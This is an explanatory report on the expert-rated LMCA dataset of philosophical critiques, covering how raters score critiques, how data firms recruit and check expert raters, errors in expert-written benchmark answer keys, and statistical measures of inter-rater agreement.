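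Raters often can't tell how to divide the credit between centrality and strength. Under approval voting, voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A critic might, for example, show that approval voting fails some formal criterion and wrongly say that the criterion is extremely important. One rater might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, which is central but which the critique barely weakens. Another might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion, which the critique refutes but which hardly matters. Though they agree entirely about the critique, the first rater might give 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength and the second might give the reverse, so that the product is 0.1 in both cases.

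The team found this ambiguity so common that they don't try to settle disagreements about centrality or strength separately. When they compare two raters, or a model with a rater, they use only the product of the two scores. They kept both scores in the rubric because the distinction helps raters think about a critique and understand each other's ratings, and because the division is sometimes clear. However, a model trained to predict centrality alone will be learning partly from arbitrary choices.

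Correctness covers everything the critique asserts, including claims its argument doesn't depend on. The rater checks logical claims where practical and empirical claims where that is easy, and otherwise estimates how likely the claim is to be true. A critique made up of accurate nitpicks can therefore have perfect correctness and almost no strength. A dense proof can score 1 for clarity if it is rigorous, even if it is hard to read. The standard example of dead weight is the complaint that a position ignores the "nuanced complexities" of an issue, when the critic never names one.

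Raters set the overall score by multiplying centrality by strength and then adjusting the result for insight, precision, errors and padding. The rubric gives no formula for this adjustment. Good writing and an original thought might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the reader has to dig it out of a confused, error-filled text. Epoch AI notes that the published LMCA results use only the overall score, which makes the adjustment more important than its place at the end of the rubric suggests.

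Other rules in the rubric put the burden of proof on the critic. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly use the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. Raters give no credit for an appeal to authority, so a critic of dualism (the view that mind and matter are distinct) gains nothing by saying that most philosophers reject it. They also give little or no credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously already know it. If someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, a critic who replies that the policy could have disadvantages but names none should get a strength of 0. But raters must not mark a critique down because they had thought of the objection themselves.

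These rules are sensible for finding objections that would change an informed person's mind. They also help explain why the average overall score in the original version was only a little above 0.3. A developer who wanted a model to encourage students, or to collect every possible worry about a plan, would need different rules and new ratings.

### Aunt Dahlia and the hidden "ought"

A pair of critiques in LMCA shows how much can depend on a small difference. Many philosophers accept a principle associated with David Hume, that nobody can validly derive a claim about what ought to be the case purely from claims about what is the case. The position is a supposed counterexample, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

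1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, because the conclusion must be true if both premises are. If the premises only state facts, then the argument gets an "ought" from an "is".

Two critiques of this argument look almost identical. Both grant that it is valid but object that one of the premises already contains an "ought". The experts gave a low score to the critique that blames premise 1 and a high score to the one that blames premise 2.

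Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, although the word "ought" makes it tempting to object to. Someone who thinks that no moral claim is ever true could accept it, just as an adult can accept that a child believes in Santa Claus. The moral commitment enters in premise 2, even though the word doesn't appear there. Given what Aunt Dahlia believes, premise 2 can be true only if Bertie really ought to marry Madeline, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has the same reason to doubt premise 2.

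The two critiques are equally central under the rubric, because the counterexample would fail if either premise contained a hidden moral claim. They are also equally clear and free of padding. They differ in strength, but a rater can see this only by following the argument.

A language model that rated the critique of premise 1 with the same rubric missed the difference. It noted that the belief described in the premise contains an "ought", gave the critique full marks for correctness and clarity, and scored it 0.9 overall as a "focused, devastating" objection. Its explanation was well organised and covered every part of the rubric, so a developer who checked only whether the model had applied the scoring rules would have found nothing wrong.

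Even the better critique is open to a reply. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs were about racehorses, premise 2 would be purely factual, so its moral content depends on premise 1. A defender of the counterexample could say that neither premise is a moral claim by itself, and a critic could answer that the two together plainly are. Raters have to judge how much of this exchange a critique must address to count as a refutation, so they can agree about the logic and still choose different scores.

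### From the first rating to the final score

Emery Cooper, a conceptual researcher at Redwood, has rated almost every critique. Cooper and colleagues count 16 exceptions in the August 2026 version, all of which Oesterheld rated. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to an AI safety research fellowship, describes Oesterheld as having a doctorate in computer science and publications on decision theory and interactions between AI systems. Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alex Kastner, all at Redwood, have each rated more than a hundred critiques to check Cooper's ratings. Lukas Gloor and Lukas Finnveden, who are not on the team, rated fewer.

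Raters don't see who or what wrote a critique, and they give their first rating without seeing anyone else's. A rating takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. Raters can spend much of that time working out what the texts mean, especially when the position is a long essay.

Cooper has rated some critiques again at a later date, without discussing them with anyone in between, which shows how stable one person's judgement is. The team also rechecked some ratings because they were far from the scores of their best model judges. This is an efficient way to find slips, but it misses mistakes that Cooper and the models share, so repeated checks could make the human ratings resemble the models' ratings more than they should. The risk is smaller if the rater changes a score only after finding a specific error.

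When two raters' scores are far apart, they usually discuss the critique. In the largest such exercise, four to six people independently rated about 50 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them in meetings. The team told raters to change a score only for a reason to do with the argument, such as learning that a colleague had read the position's conclusion differently or had noticed a false step, and not just because others disagreed.

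The dataset keeps the scores from before and after the discussion, which is useful because researchers can use them for different things. The original scores were independent, so they can be used to measure how closely experts agree. The revised scores are probably more accurate, but they aren't a fair measure of agreement, because the raters had already talked and their scores were much closer together as a result.

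The team also recorded explanations for ratings that they discussed, but most of the other ratings have no written comment. For most of LMCA, a later user who disagrees with a score therefore can't find out what the rater was thinking. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tuned a model on the numerical ratings because there were too few written reasons to train it on an expert's reasoning. The paper adds that writing out an exemplary line of reasoning is much more demanding than deciding whether a critique is good.

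### Growth since the first version

The team described the dataset in a draft dated September 2025, which they posted as a paper in July 2026. By August 2026 the dataset was already larger than the paper described.

| | Draft of September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques per position | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ratings per critique | 1.5 | 1.5 |

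The number of ratings in the draft is nearly the same as the number of critiques in the later version, so the two are easy to confuse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) still cited the July posting in September.

In the draft, the team said they would probably have more critiques rated or checked twice in later releases. The number of ratings beyond one per critique did rise, from 507 to 679, but the number of critiques rose faster. The 510 new critiques came with 682 new ratings, about 1.3 each. With a fixed amount of expert time, the team has to choose between covering more arguments and being surer about each one.

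LMCA is tiny by machine learning standards; IBM's collection of crowd-rated arguments is about twenty times as large. But LMCA greatly influences how people measure conceptual reasoning, because Cooper and colleagues give it a weight of 60 per cent in their Conceptual Reasoning Index and split the other 40 per cent equally between ACCoRD and DTBench.

### Where the data are weakest

Hiding a critique's source works only if the rater can't guess it. Frequent users of language models soon learn to recognise their prose, and a rater who suspects that a model wrote a critique may read it less charitably. The team acknowledge that authorship was sometimes recognisable. A problem unrelated to bias is that models sometimes make a correct point and then add an example that suggests they did not understand it. The raters disagreed about how much credit such a critique deserves, because it is hard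 to say whether the text makes the point or only contains the right words.

The researchers who fine-tuned Qwen on LMCA ratings also tested it on rewritten versions of the critiques. The fine-tuned model kept its advantage over the original model, and its scores for the rewrites were very close to its scores for the original texts. This gives some reassurance that it had not simply learned to penalize certain phrases, because rewording should then have made it perform worse. But a rewrite can preserve other superficial features, such as the order of the points or a confident tone, and the experiment did not test the human raters.

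Another weakness is that too few positions have both good and bad critiques. The most natural test of a judge is whether it can rank critiques of the same position, because the raters scored those against the same background. This test can't use positions that have only one critique or whose critiques are all equally poor. The team's ranking test in the draft used 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. Adding more bad critiques would not help much. If a position has one excellent critique and ten worthless ones, the test should measure whether a judge can pick out the excellent one, but with many scoring methods the result would depend mostly on whether the judge gave the worthless ones 0.02 or 0.08.

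Scores in the middle of the range are also imprecise. When two raters gave strength scores of 0.01 and 0.1, discussion usually revealed a clear reason for the difference, such as a different reading of the text. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, raters who differed by less than 0.3 sometimes could not find a reason. A strength of 0.4 is therefore better understood as "a partial success" than as a measurement. The team's ranking measure partly accounts for this by weighting each mistake by the gap between the expert's overall scores for the two critiques. A model loses only 0.02 for reversing critiques with scores of 0.45 and 0.43, but 0.8 for reversing critiques with scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

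Many of the hardest cases come from missing context, which the team take as support for their premise that arguments are easier to judge in context. One critique of the position on deaf children relies on a person-affecting view, roughly the view that an act can be wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. A child selected as an embryo has not been made worse off, because without the selection that child would not have existed. Many people find this compelling at first, but philosophers have raised well-known problems for person-affecting views. Raters had to decide whether to score the critique as it would strike a thoughtful newcomer or someone who knows those problems. The team aimed for something in between and did not always agree on where that was. A longer position text that discussed person-affecting views would have settled the matter. The team suggest choosing positions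 that supply more background and that only a well-developed critique could refute.

Finally, few people can inspect the data, because LMCA is not public and researchers have to request it from Redwood. When the team first offered access, they had more than 1,000 rated critiques and were willing to share about 500. They had no capacity to read research proposals, so they expected to approve requests mainly from people or organisations they already knew or whose work they could assess very easily. Keeping the data private makes the ratings less likely to end up in a model's training data and spoil the test, but it also means most philosophers can't check whether they agree with the ratings. Epoch AI takes its LMCA results from the team's own leaderboard.

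Some outside researchers use the dataset. Dhoot and colleagues trained models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources, then used LMCA to test whether this had damaged the models' conceptual reasoning. They found it largely unchanged.

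## Finding qualified raters and checking their work

Cooper et al. could meet to argue about a critique because LMCA had only six raters, most of them colleagues. A developer that needs thousands of expert judgements a week usually pays a specialist firm, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI or Handshake, to find the experts and manage their work. The developer has never met these experts, so it has to find out whether they understand the subject and did the work themselves.

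### From request to accepted rating

A project begins with a developer's request, perhaps for doctors to rank several answers to a diagnostic question or for philosophers to write criteria for judging an essay. The firm then looks for people by advertising on job sites and asking its own contacts.

According to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Mercor's applicants submit a résumé and have a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. The agent asks about their experience and follows up on their answers. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles also require a written exercise. Those who pass can use the result for similar projects later. Before starting work, they prove their identity, go through a background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. According to Contrary Research's profile of Surge, that company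 recruits through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose applicants have to pass tests that imitate the paid work.

An identity check can stop someone from working under another person's name, but it doesn't show that the applicant can judge an argument. An interview can expose someone who can't explain the thesis on their own résumé, though a fluent talker may do well without being a careful reader. A trial task is more informative because it resembles the job, as long as someone competent marks it. Firms rarely publish figures on how often people with false degrees get through, so the rate is hard to tell from outside.

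The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed more than 30 workers for an investigation that also appeared in Chinese, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One worker, identified by the pseudonym Katya, joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people invented questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. On other projects, one person writes a rubric, another grades the rubric and a third uses it to grade a model. A reviewer can accept the work, correct it or send it back, and the firm removes people who fall short.

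Nobody told Katya which company wanted the data or why. In medicine this may do little harm, since a dose is dangerous whatever the data are for. But a philosopher scoring an original but untidy argument would score it differently for a model that tutors beginners than for one that assists researchers. Unless the rubric covers such cases, each rater has to guess how much credit to give.

Researchers who rate their own team's material know what the data are for, can ask when an instruction makes no sense, and have little reason to rush. However, they share assumptions and want the project to succeed. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, had six annotators from the research group check 150 of its 959 main items. Two people reviewed each item, and 149 passed. This is limited evidence of quality because the annotators took the source facts as correct and answered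 three yes-or-no questions about whether each text followed the intended design. Reviewers from outside the group might have questioned the design itself.

### What counts as a qualified philosopher

Firms that recruit philosophers mostly look for a degree. Mercor's job advert *Philosophy PhD* requires a completed or in-progress doctorate in philosophy or a closely related field, although Mercor will consider someone with a master's degree and exceptional depth in one area. The application, including an AI interview, takes 20 to 30 minutes. Invisible, another data firm, describes a master's or doctorate as "ideal" in its advert *Philosophy Specialist* and mentions publications and teaching as further evidence. Aligned Labs sought 40 philosophers with either a doctorate or ten years' combined experience in industry, academia and postgraduate study.

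A doctorate shows that examiners accepted one long piece of work, usually on a narrow topic, so a Kant specialist may know very little decision theory. Requiring one can also exclude suitable people. Oesterheld, one of LMCA's raters, has a doctorate in computer science, which Mercor might not count as closely related. Experience of marking may be a better guide. The six experts in Marcoci and colleagues' study had all marked logic coursework, which involves reading other people's reasoning and deciding what is wrong with it. In Mercor's advert, teaching experience is only a "strong plus".

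The adverts also describe quite different work. Mercor's philosophers write multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and nine "plausible but subtly incorrect" ones, and supply a worked solution and academic references. Invisible's contractors talk to a model about subjects such as free will and record its errors. In another advert, *PhD Student / Graduate*, Mercor sought philosophers and other humanities PhDs to write and revise answers on general topics, so the doctorate mainly served as a sign that the person reads and writes carefully.

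Samuel Elgin describes work closer to LMCA's in a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026). Elgin gives a model a philosophical dilemma, usually a moral one, asks what people ought to do and why, and challenges the weak points in its argument. The AI firm then receives a written assessment of the model's reasoning. Another commenter reported doing the same kind of work.

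AI laboratories also hire philosophers directly. The Daily Nous list includes Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, and a July 2026 update added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". These appointments show that laboratories value philosophical training, but they are weak evidence of who rates arguments for money. The same applies to Sam Altman's statement, in The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. Kagan, in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, considers the talk of a new career path for philosophers too simple.

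### What the usual checks can catch

Firms often check raters by hiding items with known answers among the ordinary ones. Surge, for example, monitors its raters with hidden quizzes. Suppose a rater has to get at least eight out of ten yes-or-no items right. A rater who guesses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing (56/1,024), while a careful rater who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance. Ten items are enough to remove most people who aren't trying, and the firm can use the same items for everyone.

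In philosophy, the "known" answer is usually another philosopher's opinion. If good raters match it only 75 per cent of the time, nearly half of them will fail the same test. Those who pass will tend to think like whoever set the answers.

A firm could test raters using only clear cases, which can catch inattention and ignorance of the basics. A rater who sees no difference between the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument has missed a point of logic, and a few questions like DTBench's would show whether someone understands decision theory. However, these tests reveal little about how well a person judges a promising but flawed objection, which is what the developer needs an expert for.

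Showing a rater the same item twice, some weeks apart, tests their consistency without an answer key. A large difference between the two scores suggests carelessness or a change of standard. But the test won't detect a consistent bias, such as overrating long critiques, and raters may remember their first score because philosophical texts are distinctive.

A second expert can notice mistakes that no automatic check would, such as a misread premise. This works best when the second expert rates the item before seeing the first score, as LMCA's raters do. Reviewing finished work is quicker, but a reviewer who sees a plausible score and explanation may approve both without working through the argument.

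A firm can also pay a bonus to raters who agree with each other. When a question has a right answer, the easiest way to match other careful raters is to find it, but on a contested question it is easier to predict the usual opinion. A philosopher who spots a flaw that everyone else has missed would lose the bonus by reporting it, so the bonus would discourage some of the most valuable ratings.

### Mistakes in questions written by experts

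David Rein and colleagues used bonuses to encourage good questions for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions published in 2023. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each question. A second specialist answered it and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it and could use the web freely. The writer earned bonuses when the specialists were right and when the outsiders were wrong, which gave writers a reason to make their questions clear and difficult and their answer keys correct.

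The specialists averaged 65 per cent and the outsiders 34 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The specialists' score rose to 74 per cent when Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the specialists later recognised. Some of the remaining disagreements may have been errors in the answer key. The scheme would be less reliable in philosophy, where two specialists might choose the "correct" answer only because they share the writer's school of thought.

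*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a larger test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with 2,500 questions in many subjects. To keep it difficult, the organisers first put each submitted question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. This rule tends to keep questions with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer to one is counted as having failed. If experts submitted 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models could answer 90 per cent of the sound ones, only 95 sound questions would survive, along with nearly all the faulty ones. About a third of the resulting test would have wrong keys, compared with 5 per cent of the submissions.

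Expert reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The research company FutureHouse later compared the biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29 per cent of them incorrect or misleading. The exam's makers checked a health-focused subset themselves and put the rate at 18 per cent, or 25 per cent using a counting method closer to FutureHouse's.

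In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using outside specialists, models and a final panel of experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The faults they recorded included ambiguous wording and bad notation, so not all of the repaired or uncertain questions had wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was faulty. Some of this gain may come from the method, since models helped with the checking, but models had probably lost marks for many correct answers on the original exam.

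Zhai and colleagues made repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. In fields with subjective conventions or no firm way to check an answer, they left doubtful questions in the uncertain group. A philosophy question with a doubtful answer key would probably stay there however many philosophers examined it. Mercor's philosophy questions carry a similar risk, because someone may defend one of the nine "subtly incorrect" answers.

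Requiring experts to write out their reasons is a simple precaution. At the workshop that produced *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors had to submit a solution with every question, although the solutions were not used to grade the models. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the question. Contributors later read one another's questions and solutions and corrected more errors, some of them major. Philosophers who had to explain their scores might find mistakes in the same way.

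### Raters who use AI

In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model, only months after ChatGPT's release. The figure can't be applied to philosophers, because the workers were not experts and the task was ideal for a chatbot.

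Some contractors on expert projects now also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. One reported seeing colleagues use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Another admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

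Cox also obtained instructions for the contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and must not use AI even to correct their own grammar. They look for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. They must not tell the rater what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide next time. This also means that a rater who writes like a chatbot but didn't use one has no way to answer the accusation.

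These signs are mostly found in written work. A philosopher who pastes a critique into a chatbot and copies down a score of 0.6 leaves almost nothing for a reviewer to notice. The developer would then unknowingly be comparing its model with another model instead of an expert. If the rater had used a model like the one that called the bad Aunt Dahlia critique "devastating", that mistake would become part of the answer key. Requiring reasons makes cheating somewhat harder, and a live discussion makes it harder still because raters have to defend their scores when a colleague objects.

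A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Giving a contractor the same items twice would expose random choices but not a consistent preference for bad answers. A firm could find that preference only by comparing the contractor's choices with other people's.

### Time limits and unclear marking

Nearly all the workers interviewed for 凤凰网's article said their projects demanded more work in less time as they went on. One retail specialist had to write requests that would defeat a model, and her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to change her request to make them fail. Chris, a television writer, stopped the timer and finished his tasks unpaid because he feared Mercor would remove him for being slow. The firm's records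 would then have shown him finishing in the time allowed. Data companies say they need the monitoring software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

Strict time limits would be particularly harmful in philosophy, where some LMCA ratings took more than half an hour. A rater who is short of time will have to skim, and skimming favours the fluent but weak critiques that experts are supposed to catch.

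For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those who had time estimates for their tasks felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work, and 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. The respondents' median wage was $15 an hour, so few can have been highly paid specialists, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The survey is therefore better evidence about the industry in general than about philosophers.

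Workers also complain that firms reject them without a useful explanation. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one worker says that Outlier, which Scale AI owns, suspended their account for an unspecified breach of policy and never paid them. Outlier responded to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. In a class action filed in San Francisco by May 2025, workers accused Surge of wrongly treating them as independent contractors and withholding wages. Surge called the case "without merit".

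Projects can also end without warning. A screenwriter in an essay featured by Longreads was hired for and dropped from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor says it gives workers "as much notice as possible" when projects change. Katya's first project stopped after her second day and never resumed. Such short projects hurt the data as well as the workers, because raters need time and discussion of many examples to learn what a word like "strength" means in a rubric.

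## How agreement between raters is measured

Raters who interpret a rubric the same way should give similar scores to the same critique. To find out whether they do, a developer asks two or more people to judge the same items independently and calculates how closely their judgements match. Different methods of calculating agreement can give very different numbers for the same ratings.

### Categories

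Suppose two philosophers each sort 100 critiques into good and bad. They agree that 15 are good and 75 are bad. They disagree about the other ten, and each calls five of those good.

Raw agreement is the share of items that both raters label the same way, which here is (15 + 75)/100 = 0.90. Most of the critiques are bad, so high raw agreement is less informative than it would be in a balanced set. Two people who called nearly everything bad without reading it would also agree most of the time.

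Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing raw agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Chance agreement is how often the philosophers would agree if each gave out the same number of each label, but at random. Each called 20 per cent of the critiques good and 80 per cent bad, so both would say "good" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time and both would say "bad" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

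If the philosophers had instead agreed on 45 good critiques and 45 bad ones, raw agreement would still be 0.90. But each would have used both labels equally often, so chance agreement would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

| | Mostly bad critiques | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 15 | 45 |
| Both say bad | 75 | 45 |
| Disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
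| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The effect can be much larger. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined dogs' eyes to decide which dogs were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88 per cent, but kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly every eye. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between passes and fails, kappa rose to 0.77.

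Kappa can be negative even when raw agreement is high, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows. If the two philosophers agreed that 90 of 100 critiques were bad, and each rated a different five of the other ten as good, kappa would be about −0.05. The low value is a useful warning here, though some statisticians call results like this a paradox. The philosophers never agreed that a critique was good, so their labels would be little help to a developer who wanted to find good critiques.

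Gwet's AC1, in the last row of the table, estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. With two categories, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the raters call good. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) used AC2, a version for ordered scores, because of kappa's paradoxes. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. The philosophers disagreed about ten critiques in each collection, but their agreement was higher on the balanced collection by kappa and higher on the mostly bad one by AC1.

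It's therefore worth publishing the counts, or at least the agreement on each category. Agreement on "good" is twice the number of critiques both raters called good, divided by the total number of times the two raters used the label. In the mostly bad collection it is 30/40, or 0.75, compared with 150/160, or 0.94, for "bad". The vets' agreement was 94 per cent for passes and 22 per cent for fails.

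### Why the usual labels are arbitrary

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, a range that would include both of the philosophers' results. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary" and note that the vets' 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on another.

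Other coefficients have the same problem. For the intraclass correlation, a measure for numerical scores, *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* labels values from 0.40 to 0.59 "fair" and values of 0.75 or more "excellent". *Evaluating the effectiveness and limitations of online health information tools* uses a stricter scale, on which values below 0.50 are "poor" and "excellent" starts at 0.90, so a result of 0.80 is good rather than excellent.

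The kappa values at which verbal labels change, such as 0.61 and 0.75, are arbitrary. The agreement a developer needs depends on what the ratings are for. Noisy ratings may be good enough to compare two models over a thousand critiques, because many of the errors cancel out, but noisy ratings of only ten critiques would be a poor basis for dismissing a contractor. A verbal label also omits the mix of items, which can change kappa a great deal even when the raters are equally careful.

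### Scores and missing ratings

Ordinary kappa is unsuitable for scores because it treats every difference as a complete disagreement, so ratings of 0.8 and 0.9 count as much disagreement as ratings of 0.1 and 0.9. Weighted kappa fixes this for two raters by giving larger differences more weight, often in proportion to their square.

Krippendorff's alpha is more general:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. For categories, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it is usually the square of the gap, so 0.8 and 0.9 differ by 0.01, while 0.1 and 0.9 differ by 0.64. In the mostly bad collection, D_o is 0.10 and D_e is about 0.32, so alpha is 0.69, almost the same as kappa. Landis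 and Koch would call this agreement substantial, but social scientists who use alpha often want at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends alpha for messy data because it works with any number of raters and uses whatever pairs of ratings exist. This suits LMCA, whose raters scored very different numbers of critiques. But a critique with only one rating gives no information about agreement, and at least 782 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version have just one. Any figure for agreement therefore describes only the critiques with two or more ratings, and it will be misleading if those are easier or harder than average.

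The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats each score as the sum of a true score and an error. The "true" score is the average that the critique would get from all suitable raters, which is not necessarily the score it deserves. If true scores have variance σ_T² and one rater's errors have variance σ_E², then the reliability of a single rating is:

ρ₁ = σ_T²/(σ_T² + σ_E²)

Reliability depends on the items as well as the raters. If the variance of the true scores and the variance of the raters' errors are both 0.02, reliability is 0.5. If adding some very good and very bad critiques raises the variance of the true scores to 0.06, reliability rises to 0.75, even though the raters' errors are the same size as before.

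Researchers also have to decide whether it matters that some raters are more generous than others. Suppose Anna gives three critiques 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and Ben gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They put the critiques in the same order with the same gaps, but Ben is always 0.2 lower. The "absolute agreement" version of the ICC counts this as disagreement. Its formula for a single rater, which a dental study called *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* sets out, is:

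ICC = (MSB − MSE)/[MSB + (R − 1)MSE + R(MSR − MSE)/n]

Here R is the number of raters and n is the number of items. MSB, MSR and MSE are mean squares, a standard measure of variation. They measure the variation between items, the variation between raters and the remaining variation, respectively. For Anna and Ben they are 0.08, 0.06 and 0, so the ICC is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.04), or 0.67. The "consistency" version leaves out the last term in the denominator and gives 1. That version is enough if the developer only wants to rank critiques. If the developer will accept every critique that scores above 0.5, absolute agreement matters, because one critique would pass on Anna's score and fail on Ben's.

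The formula above assumes that every rater scored every item. If different people scored different items, researchers can use a one-way ICC, as *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* did because its raters had not all heard the same recordings. The one-way ICC can't separate a strict rater from a weak item, so it treats differences in strictness as error. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the ICC, so readers need to know which form a paper used.

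| Measure | Suitable judgements | Raters | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories | Two, or the average over pairs of raters | Uses items that both rated |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories | Two | Not allowed |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two | Not allowed |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores | Any number | Allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | Scores | Any number | One-way form allows different raters for each item |
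| Pairwise rank agreement | Scores or rankings | Two | Uses items that both rated |

### Getting the order right

Developers often care more about whether a judge can tell a good critique from a bad one than about the exact scores. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that two judges rank in the same order. If there are no ties, subtracting the share of pairs ranked in the opposite order from this share gives Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation. Two judges who agree on 75 per cent of pairs have a tau of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

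Cooper and colleagues preferred a ranking measure in their 2025 draft partly because measures based on the size of errors can reward caution more than judgement. Suppose every expert score is either 0 or 1, and a model that answers 0 or 1 is right 80 per cent of the time. Its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although it is no better at telling good critiques from bad ones. On LMCA's overall scores, only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score.

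The measure they chose, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares two critiques of the same position at a time. If the expert gives critique i a higher overall score than critique j, so that r_i > r_j, the model's loss is:

- 0 if the model also scores i higher
- r_i − r_j if the model scores j higher
- (r_i − r_j)/2 if the model gives them the same score

In the Aunt Dahlia example, Cooper gave the critique of premise 1 an overall score of 0 and the critique of premise 2 a score of 1. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 1, the largest possible. If it gives both 0.9, the loss is 0.5. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.95, the loss is 0, although 0.9 is much too high for a critique that fails completely. A low ranking error therefore doesn't show that a model's scores mean the same as an expert's.

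The losses are averaged within each position and then across positions, so that positions with many critiques don't dominate the result. Random guessing produces an average loss of half the gap between the expert's scores, so its loss of 0.173 implies an average gap of about 0.35. GPT-5, the best model in the draft, had a loss of 0.080, which is about 23 per cent of the loss from getting every pair wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

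The published LMCA score is instead, according to Epoch AI, the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means that the model's ratings, plotted against the experts' averages, fall on a rising straight line. Unlike the ranking error, this score also reflects comparisons between critiques of different positions, such as whether an objection to approval voting is better than an objection to a theory of freedom.

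### Averaging several raters

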